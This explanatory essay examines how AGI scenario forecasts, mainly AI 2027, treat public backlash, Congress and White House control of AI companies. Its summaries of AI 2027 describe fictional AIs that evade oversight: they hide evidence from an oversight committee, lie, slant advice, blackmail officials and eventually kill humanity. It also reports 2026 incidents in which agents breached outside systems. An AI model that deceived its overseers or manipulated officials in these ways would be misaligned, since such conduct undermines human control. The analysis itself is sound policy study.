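# How narrative AGI scenarios model public backlash, legislation and government takeover

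## What are AGI scenario forecasts, and when do they count as modelling politics?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as human experts. A scenario forecast is a dated, step-by-step story of how the future might go, offered as a prediction or as a test of a plan. Two widely read examples about AGI are Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) and AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (April 2025). Both are mostly about technology, but AI on the scale they describe would provoke a response from voters, legislators and presidents, so each also has to specify what these people do and when. Forecasters can use past trends to project computing power some way into the future, but they have no similar trend for predicting a president's decision to take over a software company.

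The term AGI covers more than one threshold, which matters when comparing dates. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses "top-expert-dominating AI" for systems better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is roughly what the *AI 2027* team means by AGI. Aschenbrenner makes a narrower claim, quoted in Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), that by 2027 models will be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. Superintelligence is a higher threshold, which AI Futures Project defines as AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

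The usual route from AGI to superintelligence is an intelligence explosion, the rapid progress that results when AI systems do most AI research and each improvement makes them faster at it. AI Futures Project measures this speedup with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company with AI help makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would make in a week and a half without it. In the story the multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 10 in June 2027 and about 50 that September, when the leading company makes about a year of algorithmic progress every week. Overall progress speeds up less, because about half of it normally comes from extra computing power, which keeps growing at its old rate. Much of the politics in these stories arises because AI research speeds up while Congress works at its usual pace.

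### The two scenarios

Daniel Kokotajlo founded AI Futures Project after breaking with OpenAI in 2024, the blogger Scott Alexander writes in *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten. Kokotajlo wrote *AI 2027* with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them livelier. The team says it aims for predictive accuracy, and it predicts that superhuman AI will change the world over the next decade more than the Industrial Revolution did. In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates coding in March 2027 and has superintelligence by December. The story has two endings: either the companies and governments keep racing and AI kills almost everyone in 2030, or OpenBrain slows down and humans stay in control. AI Futures Project supports the scenario with trend extrapolation, feedback from over 100 people and about 25 tabletop exercises,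 wargames where people play governments, companies and other actors. In their November 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues wrote that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, and put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%.

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* is a 165-page series of essays that reads more like an argument than a diary. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, and according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he launched an investment fund for AGI alongside the essays. He wanted to tell outsiders what he believed only a few hundred people could then see coming. His main claim is that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible". He reaches this date by adding up orders of magnitude of progress. Computing power grows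 by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold, algorithmic efficiency grows by about the same, and turning chatbots into agents adds more. In his forecast, automated researchers then compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, and superintelligence follows by the end of the 2020s. The US government recognises the importance of AGI and, by 2027 or 2028, starts some form of AGI project, which he calls The Project.

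### The likeliest year and the middle year

Kokotajlo told the Lawfare podcast that *AI 2027* describes one of many possible futures, the one that seemed likeliest to the team. Many readers missed the technical sense of "likeliest" here. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* distinguishes the modal year, the single most likely year for a milestone, from the median date, by which the milestone has a 50% chance of having happened. When the scenario came out, 2027 was the modal year, but Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

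A modal path, the single most likely course of events, can be much faster than its writer's own median forecast. If someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in each of the next few years, the most likely single year is 2027, but the running total does not pass 50% until 2030. Newspapers including the Guardian and the Independent compared the old modal year with newer results based on medians, which made the team's change of mind look bigger than it was. The medians did move later, Kokotajlo's to the end of 2030 and Lifland's to 2035 by January 2026, before the November update moved the forecasts sharply earlier again.

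The story also kept the year 2027 for a practical reason. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety, Lifland explains that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, and that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting. The choice of year determines much of the politics. Between April 2025 and December 2027, Americans vote in one set of federal general elections, the 2026 midterms. A story built on Lifland's median of 2031 would also have to cover the 2028 presidential election and the 2030 midterms, with candidates who had watched AI improve for years. The pace of progress in 2027 matters as much. AI Futures Project thinks that year's progress could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, so it might take about ten weeks or as long as five years, which would give legislators time to do a lot.

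### Shocks, reactions and the speed of AI

Politics can enter a forecast as an exogenous shock or an endogenous reaction. An exogenous shock, such as a war or a market crash, comes from outside the modelled process. An endogenous reaction is a political response that the forecaster derives from AI progress itself. The same event can be either. If China blockaded Taiwan for reasons unconnected with AI and the supply of chips stopped, an AI forecaster would have to treat the blockade as a shock. In *AI 2027*, Chinese hawks urge action against Taiwan because China is losing the AI race, and a blockade on those grounds would be a reaction. A writer who picks the most likely event for each month tends to leave out shocks, and Lifland told AXRP that the team probably included too few wild events.

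The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used a different method and says its scenarios are not predictions. Its researchers took nine yes-or-no conditions, such as whether AI has sped up AI research at least threefold, considered all 512 combinations, discarded the implausible or unhelpful ones and grouped the rest into roughly ten futures. Public backlash is not one of the nine conditions. The researchers list it among the upstream drivers and set a very high threshold for it, with more than 70% of American, European and Chinese citizens wanting to shut AI progress down completely. Such a backlash would make companies more likely to stop building bigger models. Job losses are in a separate list, as a consequence of how capable AI becomes, and nothing in the two lists connects them to public backlash. A set of contrasting futures can sensibly leave that connection out, but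 it is most of what a reader would want to know from a dated prediction.

If AI progress makes people hostile, and they can slow it through moratoriums, refused building permits or lawsuits, then a timeline that omits this reaction is too fast. Adding a backlash is not enough to fix the timeline, because the effect depends on when the backlash comes and how strong it is. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives nine months after automated coding. A law that takes effect in the third month might stop the process, but the same law in the tenth month would come after superintelligence had arrived. A scenario therefore needs reasons for both the timing and the strength of its backlash.

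The direction of the reaction also matters, because a frightened government may speed up AI development. In *AI 2027*, the White House draws up plans to give other companies' data centres to OpenBrain, which would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. It would use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

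Forecasters can also keep politics out of an estimate by making it conditional on a political outcome. Lifland and colleagues, for example, attach the condition "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown" to their 2027 date. This is a fair way to forecast technology, but predicting what will actually happen also requires a probability for the slowdown. Suppose, for illustration, that AI able to replace human researchers has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 if nobody slows it down, and that there is a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to delay it past that year. The overall chance of it arriving in 2027 is then 45%. The condition is more than a formality for Lifland and colleagues, who call in the same post for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

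### Disliking AI and ranking it as a problem

Backlash means organised or widespread hostility to AI that puts pressure on companies or governments. Public dislike of AI is not enough, because a voter can dislike AI and still choose a senator based on food prices. Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash* reports that 26% of American voters have positive feelings about AI and 46% have negative ones, a net figure of −20. Net approval is calculated the same way, as the percentage who approve minus the percentage who disapprove.

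An issue's salience is how high it ranks among people's concerns. The standard American measure is Gallup's monthly question asking people to name the country's most important problem, with no list to choose from. AI looks far weaker on this measure. In *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology*, a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, 96 forecasters predicted that 11.7% of Americans will name AI or computer technology in January 2028. One reason listed there for a low figure is that all technology issues together had drawn less than 0.5% of answers.

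In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has a net approval of −35% in July 2027, and in October 20% of Americans name AI as the most important problem. Polls showing that people dislike AI can support the approval figure, but they are little evidence for the second figure, which is more likely to frighten a member of Congress.

### Four grades of support

A political step in a scenario may be based on measured data, a stated mechanism or historical precedent, or what players did in a wargame. A step with no stated basis is a stipulated event. The examples in the table are invented.

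| Support | Example |
|---|---|
| Measured data | Support for a ban on new data centres has risen four points a quarter for two years, so the author has it pass 50% next spring. |
| Mechanism or precedent | AI puts lorry drivers out of work in swing states, their union funds primary challengers, and nervous senators vote for a licensing law. |
| Wargame result | In seven games out of nine, the person playing the president seized the leading company's servers after a theft, so the author has the president do the same. |
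| Nothing stated | "In June, Congress bans large training runs." |

The grades describe what a reader can check, and a stipulated event may still happen. A mechanism can also be a better guide than data. For example, a trend in attitudes to chatbots may be a poor guide to how people would treat AI that threatened most office jobs. A good account of who would lose money and whom they would blame might predict their reaction better.

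Each step in a scenario needs its own grade, because evidence for one step does not necessarily support the others. AI Futures Project calls its forecast up to the end of 2026 substantially better grounded than what follows, and that grounding consists of trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on quantitative measures had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%. That is a respectable result for a forecast of AI progress, but it provides very little evidence that the scenario can predict what Congress will do. Kokotajlo does have one striking political success, a scenario from August 2021 in which he predicted sweeping American controls on AI chip exports. That is more than most forecasters can show, but one correct prediction about export policy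 is little reason to trust a whole sequence of hearings, subpoenas and takeovers.

About 25 tabletop exercises informed *AI 2027* as a whole, but a particular step earns the wargame grade only if the team reports what players did at that point. A step that rests only on an author's sincere judgement counts as stipulated, because readers have no reasoning to assess. Lifland told AXRP that on the large questions, including government involvement, the team wrote what it thought most likely. Elsewhere in the interview, he gives a mechanism that critics can dispute, saying that AI companies will keep the government informed because officials would be angry if they later discovered hidden capabilities.

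An author models politics when a political step follows from earlier events in the story, affects what happens next and has some stated support. A protest that nobody in the story responds to doesn't count. Many steps will meet these criteria only in part, because whether something happens, when it happens and how large it is are separate claims. For example, a leak about dangerous AI would plausibly anger the public, and there are precedents for that, but the author needs separate support for the month of the leak and for the share of Americans who then call AI the country's biggest problem.

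## What does AI 2027 say the public, Congress and the White House will do?

Americans dislike AI throughout *AI 2027*, but they have almost no effect on events until October 2027, when a leaked memo sets off a sudden backlash. By then OpenBrain's AI is making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, and in one of the two endings superintelligence is two months away. Before the leak, the president and a few dozen officials make nearly all the political decisions, and most of the country doesn't know what those decisions are about.

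### Before the leak

Organised opposition first appears in late 2026, when 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. OpenBrain has just released a cheap model, the job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil, and many people fear that the next models will take their jobs. But AI has also created jobs, and the stock market has risen 30% over the year. Nobody in the story responds to the protest. AI 2027 also leaves out the midterm elections of November 2026, so readers never learn which party controls Congress when it starts to matter in the story a year later.

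Around the same time, the Department of Defense quietly begins hiring OpenBrain directly for cyber work, data analysis and research. AI 2027 names a specific type of contract to be concrete, but says it is not at all confident in that detail. The contract matters more than the protest because the government later uses it to gain a say in running the company.

In January 2027 OpenBrain decides not to release its new model, Agent-2. Only about 200 of the company's staff, 50 government officials and Chinese spies know what the model can do. The officials, none of whom are members of Congress, come from the White House, the Departments of Defense and Energy, the federal cybersecurity agency and the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

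OpenBrain briefs the executive branch in February because that branch is "basically the only actor that can stop them now". In a footnote, AI Futures Project dismisses Congress and the courts as too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed. OpenBrain also hopes the White House will cut red tape, help with security, override state AI laws and perhaps hold back the company's competitors.

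Officials care most about Agent-2's hacking ability. It is only slightly worse than the best human hackers, and OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once, so AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities, behind whatever crisis is current. Someone suggests nationalising OpenBrain, and a staffer drafts a memo that gives the president options from business as usual to a full takeover. The president defers to advisers from the tech industry, who tell him that nationalisation would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", and he only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's Pentagon contract. Soon afterwards China steals Agent-2, but he still doesn't take over the company. The White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team and orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, the leading Chinese AI company, but the attacks do little damage.

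By May the president and his advisers agree that AGI is probably imminent. They wonder whether an economic crisis is coming, but OpenBrain is keeping its best models to itself, which gives the administration some time before people lose their jobs. Most politicians, academics and journalists still underestimate how fast AI is improving. The Pentagon contract now requires security clearances, and OpenBrain sidelines or fires employees who sympathise with AI safety because it fears they might become whistleblowers.

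The first demand for regulation that AI 2027 describes comes from OpenBrain's American rivals. In July 2027 they are falling behind and push for immediate rules to slow OpenBrain down, but they fail because OpenBrain has the president's support. OpenBrain responds by announcing that it has achieved AGI and releasing Agent-3-mini, a cheaper version of its best model at the time. Agent-3-mini is very useful, and 10% of Americans, mostly young people, consider an AI a close friend. But the public still thinks of AI as a plot by big tech companies to steal jobs, and OpenBrain's net approval is −35% (25% approve, 60% disapprove and 15% are unsure).

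In August OpenBrain's net approval rating is falling towards −40%. The White House knows how unpopular AI is but believes that the United States will lose catastrophically to China if it stops developing more capable systems. It therefore concentrates on the arms race and placates voters with job training programmes, unemployment insurance and reminders of the booming stock market. Voters can get compensation for AI's effects at this stage, but they cannot change the pace of development. The White House also tightens chip export controls, wiretaps OpenBrain's employees, and makes contingency plans for giving rivals' data centres to OpenBrain under the Defense Production Act (DPA) and for military strikes on data centres in China. Chinese diplomats suggest an arms control treaty but receive no substantive reply.

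### The leak

In September, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is working against them, and circulate a memo. They want the company to suspend Agent-4 and go back to an older model. The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind.

A whistleblower gives the memo to the New York Times in October. The public first learns about Agent-4 from the resulting article, which also covers its ability to help make bioweapons, persuade people and automate most white-collar jobs. A massive backlash follows, with help from Chinese and Russian propaganda bots. Congress subpoenas administration officials, OpenBrain executives and members of the safety team. Many legislators, especially in the opposition party, call stopping AI their top priority, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important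 problem. In a footnote to the slowdown ending, AI 2027 adds that AI tops Gallup's list of such problems for the first time.

The jump in October comes mainly from what people have learned, not from mass unemployment. AI now does 25% of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024, but it has also created some jobs, and economists disagree about the overall effect. Unemployment has risen only 1% in a year and is still well within its historic range. The timing of the backlash therefore depends heavily on one whistleblower's decision to talk to a newspaper. If the whistleblower had waited until December, the article would have come out after superintelligence arrived.

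The White House was nervous before the article appeared, because AI had repeatedly progressed faster than it expected over the previous year. It worries that the AI is misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend), that OpenBrain is becoming too powerful, and that people will lose their jobs. It amends the Pentagon contract to set up an Oversight Committee, where several government employees sit alongside OpenBrain's leaders. It then tells the public that OpenBrain was out of control and that the government has now established much-needed oversight. The backlash presumably speeds this up, but each of the three worries would give a government reason to act without it.

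The White House also considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive with someone it trusts, but backs off after intense protests by employees. The 10,000 people who marched in Washington had not changed the government's mind. European leaders accuse the United States of "creating rogue AGI" and hold summits to demand a pause, with India, Israel, Russia and China joining in, but the summits also achieve nothing in either ending.

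### Two votes of 6–4

The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all use of Agent-4 inside the company. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that America would lose its lead if OpenBrain slowed down, unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a last-minute treaty. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes more safety training and better monitoring, which would let OpenBrain continue at almost full speed.

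The story then splits into two endings. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending, and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending. Two members changing sides would reverse either result. AI Futures Project doesn't say how the government's or the company's representatives vote, so readers can't tell whether the members who switch are the ones who answer to an elected president.

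AI 2027 cites immense public pressure and the members' own fears of misalignment as causes of the vote to slow down. It doesn't mention public pressure in explaining the vote to continue, even though both votes follow the same article, subpoenas and poll. Public anger is equally strong in both cases, so it can't account for the different outcomes. It improves the cautious members' chance of winning but doesn't guarantee that they will.

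AI Futures Project wrote the race ending first, as the course of events that seemed most plausible. It then went back to the vote and wrote the slowdown ending, the path it thought most likely to leave humans in control. So the team's best guess was that a huge backlash in October 2027 would fail to slow AI down. The team thinks slowing down is the better choice, but it doesn't recommend much of what follows in the slowdown ending, and its own proposal is far more cautious. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the team now wants to delay superintelligence to 2040.

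### The race ending

After the vote to continue, OpenBrain applies quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the underlying problem. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 works out what evidence would make the Oversight Committee halt development and keeps the committee from seeing any. China is now three months behind and desperate for a slowdown, and its leader offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause AI. Most Americans want their government to negotiate, but OpenBrain's leaders argue to the president that he has no reason to stop when America is winning, and he agrees. He faces no political consequences for this in the scenario.

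In December the most powerful members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders get access to Agent-5. Almost everyone with access spends hours a day with it, and those who refuse lose out to rivals who use it. Agent-5 slants its advice, brokers favours between politicians, and may blackmail an especially stubborn official when it is extremely sure of getting away with it. Agent-5 does ordinary lobbying extremely well, but AI Futures Project avoids claiming that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything. The team thinks the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good as a typical corporate lobbyist.

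Two months after the subpoenas, politics is friendlier and less partisan, and the holiday season is a time of "incredible optimism". Such a fast recovery is hard to believe. Agent-5 might well win over a few hundred officials who talk to it every day, but the general public can't use it until 2028. AI 2027 mentions soaring GDP and impressive new apps, which might cheer people up. It leaves out what happens to the subpoenas, any resulting hearings, and the many legislators who had just made stopping AI their top priority.

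By mid-2028 people are losing their jobs to AI, but copies of Agent-5 in government manage the change so skilfully that people are "happy to be replaced". Those who warned of disaster are mocked. The race ending includes no presidential election, though one is due in November 2028. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs arrange a sham peace and hand over to a joint successor. This new AI has so much influence over government and media that it easily gets permission to expand its factories into populated areas, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone.

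### The slowdown ending

AI research continues after the vote to slow down. OpenBrain locks the shared memory that half a million copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, and brings in several dozen outside researchers. After the researchers catch Agent-4 lying, OpenBrain shuts it down and trains Safer-1, a less capable model that reasons in plain English so that humans can read its chain of thought.

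The president and the chief executive announce that they are taking safety very seriously, but the public isn't placated. Some people want AI shut down, others want to race faster, some want the government to save them, and others blame the government. The mood turns more hostile to AI, but people can't agree on what exactly is wrong, which would make it hard for a legislator to turn their anger into a bill. Congress passes a few payments for workers who have lost their jobs, similar to its COVID pandemic payments. These are the only measure that AI 2027 explicitly has Congress pass in either ending.

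In November OpenBrain has lost a month and DeepCent is rushing ahead, so the president turns to the plan from August. He negotiates with the heads of the other American AGI companies, who agree to a form of soft nationalisation, meaning government control without state ownership. He then uses the DPA to shut down the five main rivals' AGI projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The rivals' leaders accept token payments and agree not to sue in return for a place in the merged project. In the story, their cooperation makes the step legally possible, though it may not be lawful in reality. OpenBrain has absorbed its competitors within about a month of the vote, although the public wanted it restrained.

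The Oversight Committee now consists of five to ten tech executives and five to ten government officials, including the president. It controls what the AI may do, and the AI Futures Project mentions no seats for Congress. Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that such a group would be too divided to be crushingly dictatorial, but that one could still fairly call its rule "technofeudalism".

In February 2028 the president asks Safer-3, the latest model, for advice, and it sets out three strategies towards China: do nothing, race hard or make a deal. He chooses to race. Ordinary people see job losses accelerating, and populists across the political spectrum demand stricter controls. By the March primaries, AI is the main thing on the public's mind, and most people want it to stop. OpenBrain's net approval is around −20%, much better than the previous August, though AI 2027 doesn't explain the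 improvement. The vice president, who is running to succeed the president, campaigns on the administration's record of preventing dangerous superintelligence. Every candidate supports a safety net for people who lose their jobs, promises to be tough on OpenBrain's leaders, and offers some combination of beating China and staying safe, but none promises to stop AI.

Safer-3 could be the best campaign adviser in the world, and the committee then decides to give both major parties equal access to it for the election. Some members act on principle, and others worry that a colleague might leak. They also expect that Congress, the public and the courts would react badly if a committee chose the next president. Fear of a backlash restrains the committee enough to keep the election mostly fair, but it has no effect on the AI research.

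Superintelligence arrives in April, seven months before the election. In May the president announces it, and OpenBrain releases a smaller version with undisclosed instructions to improve public sentiment about AI. Both parties promise a basic income to anyone who loses a job. In July the American and Chinese AIs negotiate a treaty. Under it, both countries will replace their chips with new ones that run only AI that obeys the treaty. AI 2027 lists public support for a deal as one reason the governments accept, along with unease about the pace of progress and the AIs' argument that each side can check on the other. The public also supported talks in the race ending, but the president ignored that support. In this ending, the treaty goes through after the AIs have worked out the terms.

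The vice president trails badly in March but leads by five points by September. His opponent argues that Congress should control the AI instead of an unelected committee. The vice president answers that Congress would be much too slow, and the public mostly accepts this. He wins easily in November. As in the race ending, AI manages the job losses so well that people are happy to be replaced, and AI 2027 uses almost the same sentence to describe this in both endings. Robots and basic income follow in 2029, and around 2030 AIs help to organise a bloodless coup in China, which becomes a democracy. Countries then join a world government that the United States plainly controls.

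### What changes the pace of AI

| Date | Event | Trigger | Effect on the pace of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | 10,000 people protest in Washington | Fear of job losses | None |
| February 2027 | President declines to nationalise OpenBrain | Briefing on Agent-2's hacking skills | None |
| July 2027 | Rival companies demand regulation | They are falling behind | None; OpenBrain responds by releasing a new model |
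| August 2027 | White House offers job training and unemployment insurance | AI's unpopularity | None |
| October 2027 | Congress issues subpoenas | Leaked memo | None stated |
| October 2027 | White House sets up the Oversight Committee | Its fears about misalignment, OpenBrain's power and jobs, around the time of the backlash | Depends on the vote |
| October 2027, race ending | Committee votes to continue | Leaders persuade themselves that the risks are under control | Superintelligence in December 2027 |
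| November 2027, race ending | President rejects a pause treaty | OpenBrain's leaders say America is winning | Race continues |
| October 2027, slowdown ending | Committee votes to slow down | Public pressure and members' own fears | Speedup of AI research falls from 70 times to 20; superintelligence in April 2028 |
| Late 2027, slowdown ending | Congress pays displaced workers | Growing hostility to AI | None |
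| November 2027, slowdown ending | President merges rivals' computing power into OpenBrain | DeepCent is catching up | Faster: OpenBrain's share of world computing power rises from 20% to 50% |
| July 2028, slowdown ending | United States and China agree a treaty | AI negotiators, unease about the pace, public support | Limits which AI the new chips can run, after superintelligence |

In AI 2027, the backlash helps bring about a vote to slow down, which delays superintelligence by about four months, from December 2027 to April 2028. In the story this is enough to save humanity, because researchers use the time to replace Agent-4 with AI that they can understand. But it is a small delay for a public that mostly wants AI to stop, and it is short because the president follows the slowdown almost at once with a merger that speeds research up again. Anyone who expects an angry public to get a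 year's delay or a permanent ban has to disagree with AI Futures Project about both the vote and what happens after it.

In AI 2027, Congress never passes a law that restrains AI development. The government controls OpenBrain through a Pentagon contract, an executive committee and the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to consent to treaties, but AI 2027 describes no Senate vote on the treaty. Presidents can sometimes avoid a vote by making an executive agreement, and AI 2027 doesn't specify whether the president does so here.

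AI 2027 discusses how Congress might regain some power after 2028. People would eventually realise how much the Oversight Committee controls and demand that it hand this power to democratic institutions. If the committee were united and had every AI in government, industry and the army on its side, Congress couldn't do much. If the members fell out and some of them went to Congress or the press, no faction could count on all the AIs, and legislators would have real influence again. AI Futures Project considers both outcomes plausible. It thinks the committee's members would probably have settled the matter among themselves in 2028, while the public was still choosing a president.

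## Why do AI 2027's authors expect backlash to come late and change little?

The AI Futures Project expects backlash to come late because companies will keep their most alarming AI to themselves and polls on national priorities move slowly. It expects the backlash to change little because officials will fear losing to China and AI will improve faster than governments can act. The team never sets out these four reasons together, so this list is a reconstruction from the scenario's footnotes and a spring 2025 blog post replying to critics.

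The technical forecasts are documented in much more detail than the political ones. AI Futures Project links to five research supplements from the scenario, on timelines, takeoff (how fast AI gets from automated coding to superintelligence), computing power, security and AI's possible goals. None is devoted to voters, Congress or the president. Peter Johnson, a critic on Reddit and LessWrong, objected that one of the timelines models predicts AGI within a few years almost regardless of where it starts, even from "a sloth with an abacus". The team conceded that this part of the model was quick and dirty, though it still thought the trend was a real possibility. Critics can't test the political claims this way because the team has published no model of them. Those claims may still be right, but each rests on a few sentences and the team's judgement. The team also doesn't cite any results from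 its tabletop exercises when replying to critics.

### Secrecy

The argument from secrecy goes roughly as follows:

1. The most capable AI stays inside the company that built it.
2. People react to AI that they can use or read about.
3. So the public reacts late, and may need a leak to react at all.

AI 2027 gives ordinary business reasons for the secrecy. When OpenBrain holds back Agent-2 in January 2027, the model is still improving quickly with further training, and the company would rather use it for research than sell it. Companies often wait a few months between getting a result and releasing a product anyway. OpenBrain also has a convenient excuse for not informing the public, because safety researchers have warned for years that AI able to automate AI research would be dangerous. Britain's AI Safety Institute isn't told about the model either, because OpenBrain promised to share models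 with it before deployment but counts only deployment outside the company.

Even a short delay can leave the public far behind. OpenBrain has Agent-3 in March 2027, and the public gets a cheaper version in July. At OpenBrain's speed in June, ten times the ordinary pace, those four months amount to about three years of algorithmic progress that the public hasn't seen.

Secrecy is a plausible mechanism, but it doesn't explain the whole delay. The public can use Agent-3-mini, which is better than a typical OpenBrain employee, from July, but the backlash doesn't come until October. AI 2027 describes the public conversation in July as confused, with everyone aware that something big is happening and no one agreeing on what it is. That may be a good guess about how people would behave, but it is a different explanation from secrecy.

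Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, doubts that a company could stay so quiet. He argues that AI progress is "homeostatic", meaning that it slows itself down as AI becomes more important. Nimble start-ups turn into corporate service providers, companies use more of their chips to serve customers and fewer for research, and society pushes back. Leicht expected the AI 2027 team to answer that most of the development in its story happens out of public view, before society has much to push back against. He responded that investors are betting money on predictions about AI, and governments are betting favourable regulation. As the sums grow, he argued, both will want more proof, which has to come from AI that people are visibly using with success.

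AI Futures Project agrees that these effects are real and important, but replies that the intelligence explosion takes only about a year. It argues that private demonstrations would keep investors paying for that long, and cites Safe Superintelligence, a start-up valued at $30 billion without having made a product. This is weak evidence for a company of OpenBrain's size, because a $30 billion valuation doesn't mean investors put in $30 billion, and in the scenario OpenBrain spends $40 billion on computing power in 2026 alone.

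AI Futures Project could have made a better reply to Leicht from its own figures. It gives OpenBrain $35 billion of revenue in 2026, which would pay most of that year's computing costs. A company that earns so much from last year's model can probably wait a while before releasing the next one. But by making this reply, the team would accept much of Leicht's argument, because the revenue comes from AI that millions of people have seen at work, and some of them will have lost jobs to it.

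The reply also deals only with investors. Private demonstrations would not win over the local officials and voters who have to live with the data centres, and who could object to them without having heard of Agent-2. By the end of 2026 in the scenario, OpenBrain's data centres need 6 gigawatts of power, and AI accounts for 2.5% of American generating capacity. When discussing how countries might verify a treaty, the team remarks that large data centres are hard to miss.

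Max Harms, an AI safety researcher who mostly liked the scenario, expects companies to release models as capable as Agent-3 rather than keep them in-house. He also expects several companies to race each other without one clear leader. The two objections are connected, because a company with close rivals loses customers when it holds back a model. AI Futures Project answers that most industries have a technological leader, and that during an intelligence explosion a lead of a few months becomes a large gap in capability. That is a fair answer about the leader, but the team doesn't address releases in its brief reply. The scenario partly supports Harms on releases, since OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini in response to its rivals' new models.

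### What companies disclosed in 2026

The events of 2026 partly test this argument, and the closest match to Agent-2 is Claude Mythos Preview. In April its developer, Anthropic, restricted access to the model because of a leap in its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. OpenBrain tells only a few officials about Agent-2, but Anthropic announced its model publicly, and outsiders were soon arguing about how good it was. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws. That same month Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*).

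Companies also published incidents that made them look bad. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) discusses four cases in which the company's models broke into real outside systems during tests. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). But the Australian government didn't hear until September that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data portal in June, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

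The strong version of the secrecy premise did badly. People could read about an alarming hacking AI two months before they could use one like it, and no whistleblower was needed. A weaker version did better, because companies still controlled who had access and sometimes took months to admit to incidents. A three-month delay is tolerable at the pace of 2026, but in the race ending, OpenBrain goes from Agent-4 to its successor in about two months.

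AI Futures Project could fairly answer that the secrecy in its scenario really begins in 2027. Announcing a powerful model attracts customers and investors, but a company might stop announcing its models once their main use is to build the next ones. However, AI 2027 has the gap between internal and public capabilities opening in early 2026, so evidence from that year has some bearing on the argument. The argument is much stronger than a bare assertion because it gives a mechanism, but the best real comparison so far goes against it.

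### Inertia

The argument from inertia began as a reply to AI Explained, a YouTube channel whose host, Philip, thought the team was underestimating how unhappy the public would be about AI that can hack autonomously. AI Futures Project stood by a specific prediction, that only 4% of Americans will name AI in Gallup's most-important-problem question in 2027. Part of its defence was secrecy again. The rest is about the poll:

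1. Few people name any particular problem, even one that worries a lot of them.
2. Climate change worries a lot of people, and it had got 1% the month before.
3. Hacking AI, once it exists, is unlikely to cause more than four times as much concern as climate change does now.
4. So about 4% is a reasonable forecast for AI.

The 4% figure refers to the response to hacking AI, which OpenBrain has from the start of the year, so it presumably describes the months before the leak raises the figure to 20%. Concern therefore stays low for most of the year, then jumps fivefold because of a newspaper article.

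That jump makes the comparison with climate change look odd. Climate change is slow, and the people who care most about it have had decades to get used to it. An AI that breaks into banks would be new. If a single article can raise AI to 20%, shocks move the poll more easily than gradual change does, and the forecast depends on how many shocks come before October. Several publicised AI break-ins in the spring might have much of the effect that the leak has in the story. The team argues for the 4% but gives no reason for choosing 20% as the later figure over 10% or 40%.

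The observation about the poll is sound. One reason listed on Metaculus for a low forecast is that even the biggest issues get modest scores, with immigration at 14%, inflation at 9% and democracy at 5%, although people can name more than one problem. Still, Metaculus forecasters predicted 11.7% for January 2028, nearly three times the team's figure, and another snapshot of the same question showed 19.3%. The comparison is loose because the question also counts answers about computers and technology in general, and because January 2028 comes after the leak in the story, though the forecasters had no reason to assume a leak.

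A survey ranking issues by importance gives the argument mixed support. Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 8,559 people online in January 2026 about 39 issues. AI ranked 29th, which is roughly consistent with inertia, but it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find* reports the same ranking and adds that AI had overtaken climate change, guns, abortion, child care and petrol prices in importance for most voters.

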